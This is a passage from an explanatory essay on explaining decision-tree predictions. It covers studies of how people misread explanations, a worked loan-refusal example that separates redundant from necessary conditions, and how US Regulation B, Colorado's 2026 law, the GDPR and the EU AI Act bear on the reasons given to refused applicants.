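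Xuan and colleagues tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. They recruited 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Ninety-nine participants saw explanations of a decision tree, and the rest saw explanations of a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. Both models predicted a person's risk of chronic disease from seven measurements, such as blood glucose and body mass index.

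Each participant saw four kinds of explanation: the model itself, a ranking of its features, a map of how two features affected the prediction, and a counterfactual. For each explanation, they judged two statements, one that they could settle from the explanation and one that they could not, by answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer".

| Explanation | Correct on the statement it could settle |
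|---|---|
| Map of two features | 85% |
| Ranking of features | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The model itself | 50% |

These figures combine the two models. Guessing would give about 33%, so people did not do especially well when they could see the whole model. They did worse on statements that the explanations did not settle. Even with counterfactuals, where they did best, only 39% correctly answered "cannot infer". People who were wrong about these statements tended to be more confident than people who were right. The difference was statistically significant for the model itself and for the ranking of features.

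People shown the decision tree tended to assume that the feature tested at the root was the most important. For example, participants had to judge the statement that blood pressure had the most impact on a particular person's result, and the expected answer was "cannot infer". "Most impact" is vague, so some participants may have had a reasonable meaning in mind, and the study probably overstates how many misread the tree. The same assumption could still mislead people in the phone company's case.

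A month-to-month customer with 1 support call and 24 months' tenure gets the label "stays". The first condition on the path, the month-to-month contract, is the only redundant one. The customer would also get "stays" with an annual contract, so a manager who assumed that the first condition mattered most would be wrong.

Redundant conditions might make an explanation more persuasive. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) collected about 3,000 judgments of how plausible people found different rules. They found no strong preference for short rules, and a weak preference for longer ones in some subjects. So a company that chose explanations by asking customers which they found most convincing might keep conditions that the prediction does not need.

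None of these studies directly tested whether people mistake a redundant condition for a cause. Piltaver and colleagues' third task came closest, since it required people to identify features that did not matter. But it asked what would put an animal in another class, not which conditions on its current path were unnecessary. *Editable XAI* (2026) asked people to judge statements such as "Only people over 40 can be classified as High Income", which can reveal whether they think a rule describes the only way to get a result. These questions were used to check that participants could read the rules, not to measure how common the mistake is.

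Researchers could test this directly by showing some people Ana's full path and others the path without "fewer than 4 support calls". They could then ask both groups whether the tree's label would change if Ana made 6 calls, which would detect mistakes about the tree, and whether her small number of calls is a reason she might leave, which would detect mistakes about Ana.

### A refused loan

These mistakes matter more when a company has a legal duty to explain its decision. Predicting that Ana will leave and offering her a discount usually creates no such duty, but refusing someone credit often does.

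Suppose a bank uses a decision tree to decide on loans. It approves anyone whose existing debt payments are at most 40% of their income. Of those above 40%, it refuses anyone who has missed a payment in the past two years. It approves the rest unless they have a credit history under 3 years and want more than $10,000. Clara asks for $15,000, and the bank refuses. Her path has four conditions: her debt payments are more than 40% of her income, she hasn't missed a payment in the past two years, her credit history is under 3 years, and she wants more than $10,000.

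| Condition on the path | Clara's record | Result if only this changed enough to fail the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Debt payments above 40% of income | 46% | approved |
| No missed payments in two years | none | refused |
| Credit history under 3 years | 2 years | approved |
| Loan above $10,000 | $15,000 | approved |

The second condition is in Clara's favor and is redundant. Her debt, short history and large request guarantee the refusal whether or not she has missed a payment. The other three are necessary, since changing any one would have led to approval.

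Her good payment record is unnecessary for explaining the refusal, but the advice to borrow less depends on it. If she had missed a payment, asking for a smaller loan would not have helped.

### Specific reasons under US federal law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives refused applicants a right to the specific reasons. The lender can include them in the refusal or tell the applicant how to request them. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the statement to be specific and to give the principal reasons. It is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet the lender's internal standards. So the bank could not tell Clara only that she landed in a high-risk leaf.

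Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe factors it actually considered. If the lender uses a credit scoring system, it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. According to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The bank would therefore need to shorten a path with a dozen conditions by deciding which were the principal ones.

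The reasons to give Clara seem clear. The bank could state that her debt payments are too high for her income, her credit history is too short and the loan she requested is too large. Each of these counted against her, and together they guarantee the refusal. The tree also considered that she had missed no payments, but that is not a reason for refusing her.

Copying the path into a notice could make this worse. The commentary lets a lender name a factor without saying how it hurt the applicant, for example "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". If software turned each condition on Clara's path into a feature name, the notice would list "payment history" among the reasons. She would probably conclude that the bank had found a missed payment, and might waste time looking for an error in her credit report. The bank needs to remove favorable conditions before shortening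 the rest to feature names.

Checking what happens when one feature changes can also miss reasons. Suppose another applicant, Dan, has the same record as Clara and makes the same request, but has missed a payment. His path has only two conditions, high debt payments and a missed payment. Changing the missed payment alone would not get him approved, because he would then be denied as Clara was. By this test, debt would be his only reason, even though the missed payment ended his path.

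A notice based on Dan's path would list both debt and the missed payment, which seems closer to what Regulation B requires because the tree used both to refuse him. But Dan might reasonably, though wrongly, expect approval if he proved the missed payment was a mistake. The regulation does not require the bank to tell him what would have led to approval. For scoring systems, the commentary allows various methods of choosing reasons and gives two examples, both of which compare the applicant's points on each factor with other applicants' averages. Neither example applies directly to a path, because a path gives no points.

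There is now less federal guidance on this subject. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give specific, accurate reasons even when they use a complex algorithm. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders cannot tick reasons on a sample form if those reasons do not reflect the actual decision. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*.

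The withdrawal did not repeal the act or Regulation B, so the bank still has to give Clara its principal reasons. The withdrawal makes little difference to a bank with a four-test tree, which can easily identify the factors it used. It leaves more room for argument about models whose reasons are hard to identify, and about how closely a notice has to match the actual reasons.

### Colorado's new rules

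Colorado will add state duties for decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. Governor Jared Polis signed the law on May 14, 2026, and it replaces a broader AI law from 2024, according to the National Law Review (2026). Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that materially influences important decisions in areas including lending, insurance, employment and housing. It excludes advertising and marketing and does not list phone service, so a discount offer to Ana would probably fall outside it.

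If the bank's tree materially influences Clara's refusal, the bank must send her certain information within 30 days. The bank must describe the decision and the technology's role in it in plain language, and explain how to request more details, such as the system's name and version and the types and sources of personal data it used. The bank must also explain her rights to correct inaccurate data and, as far as commercially reasonable, to have a person reconsider the decision.

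A marked path would cover only part of this. It would show which of Clara's data the tree tested, but not where the data came from or whether a loan officer could have overruled the tree. The law's text does not explicitly require the bank to send her a path or a list of conditions, or to tell her what would have changed the result.

The path could be more useful to the person who reviews her case. The reviewer must have access to enough information to understand the main factors behind the output, and must not simply defer to it. From Clara's path, the reviewer would know to look at her debt, credit history and loan amount. Dan's reviewer would also need the rest of the tree, because if Dan proved that the missed payment was an error, his corrected record would follow Clara's path, and his short credit history and large loan request would then decide the outcome.

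The law lets a lender skip a second notice if its federal notice also meets Colorado's disclosure requirements. A list of principal reasons may not be enough, so the bank would have to check that the notice also describes the tree's role and covers Clara's rights. The bank must also keep records of its compliance for at least three years. Keeping the version of the tree that made each decision would help, since a retrained tree could give a different path.

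The law requires the state's attorney general to adopt rules on these disclosures by January 1, 2027, but the details are not yet final. The state published an interim draft on October 6, 2026 and held a hearing on October 26. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that the final rules would appear only shortly before the deadline and asked for at least twelve months to comply. Consumer groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), asked for stronger rules. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that California's rules on automated decisions take effect on January 1, 2027, so a lender working in both states may have to meet two sets of requirements.

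### What European law adds

If Clara applied to a bank in the European Union that used the same tree, data protection law would come closer to requiring an explanation of the decision itself. When a company makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means, the General Data Protection Regulation gives that person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in case C-203/22 on February 27, 2025.

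The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria, relying on an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The court held that the customer could require an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using her personal data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

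Clara's path seems to meet much of this standard. It is short, comes from the model that made the decision, and shows which of her data the tree used. A path with 40 tests might be the kind of detailed description the court rejected. A surrogate's path would have a different problem, because it describes another model's procedure instead of the one applied to her.

There is also a stronger case for including the favorable condition here than in a US notice. The court wanted people to be able to understand which of their data a company had used in the decision, and the tree did use Clara's payment record. Listing it with the three reasons for refusal would still mislead her, but the bank could mention it separately: "You had no missed payments, which counted in your favor but was not enough for approval."

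The court also suggested that, for a credit profile like the one in this case, it could be enough to explain the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. This is the clearest sign that information about changes can satisfy the law, though it does not require a list of counterfactuals for every applicant. The path alone does not provide this information, so the bank would have to look at the other leaves and tell Clara, for example, that the tree would have approved a loan of $10,000 if everything else had stayed the same.

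To explain all the ways Dan could get approved, the bank would have to mention features that are not on his path. He could reduce his debt payments to 40% of his income. Otherwise, he would need a record without missed payments and either a longer credit history or a smaller loan. The court referred to changes in the data "taken into account", but the program never tested Dan's credit history or loan amount, and the judgment does not settle whether the bank would have to include them. If the bank left them out, Dan would get a correct account of the tests the program ran but a poor idea of how to get a loan.

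Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides another right to an explanation. It applies when an organization bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, and the decision significantly harms someone's interests. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

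The data protection rule concerns decisions made solely by automated means, so Article 86 could matter if a loan officer made the final decision on Clara's application. Her path would explain the tree's recommendation, but the bank would also have to explain how the officer used it. If the officer refused her because of something the tree never tested, such as an unstable job, the path would leave out a main element of the decision.

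The AI Act originally set Article 86 to begin applying on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, until December 2, 2027 at the latest for those used in areas such as credit. The proposal would delay the part of the act that classifies and regulates these systems, but not Article 86 itself. Because Article 86 depends on that classification, the delay could still affect when people can use Article 86.
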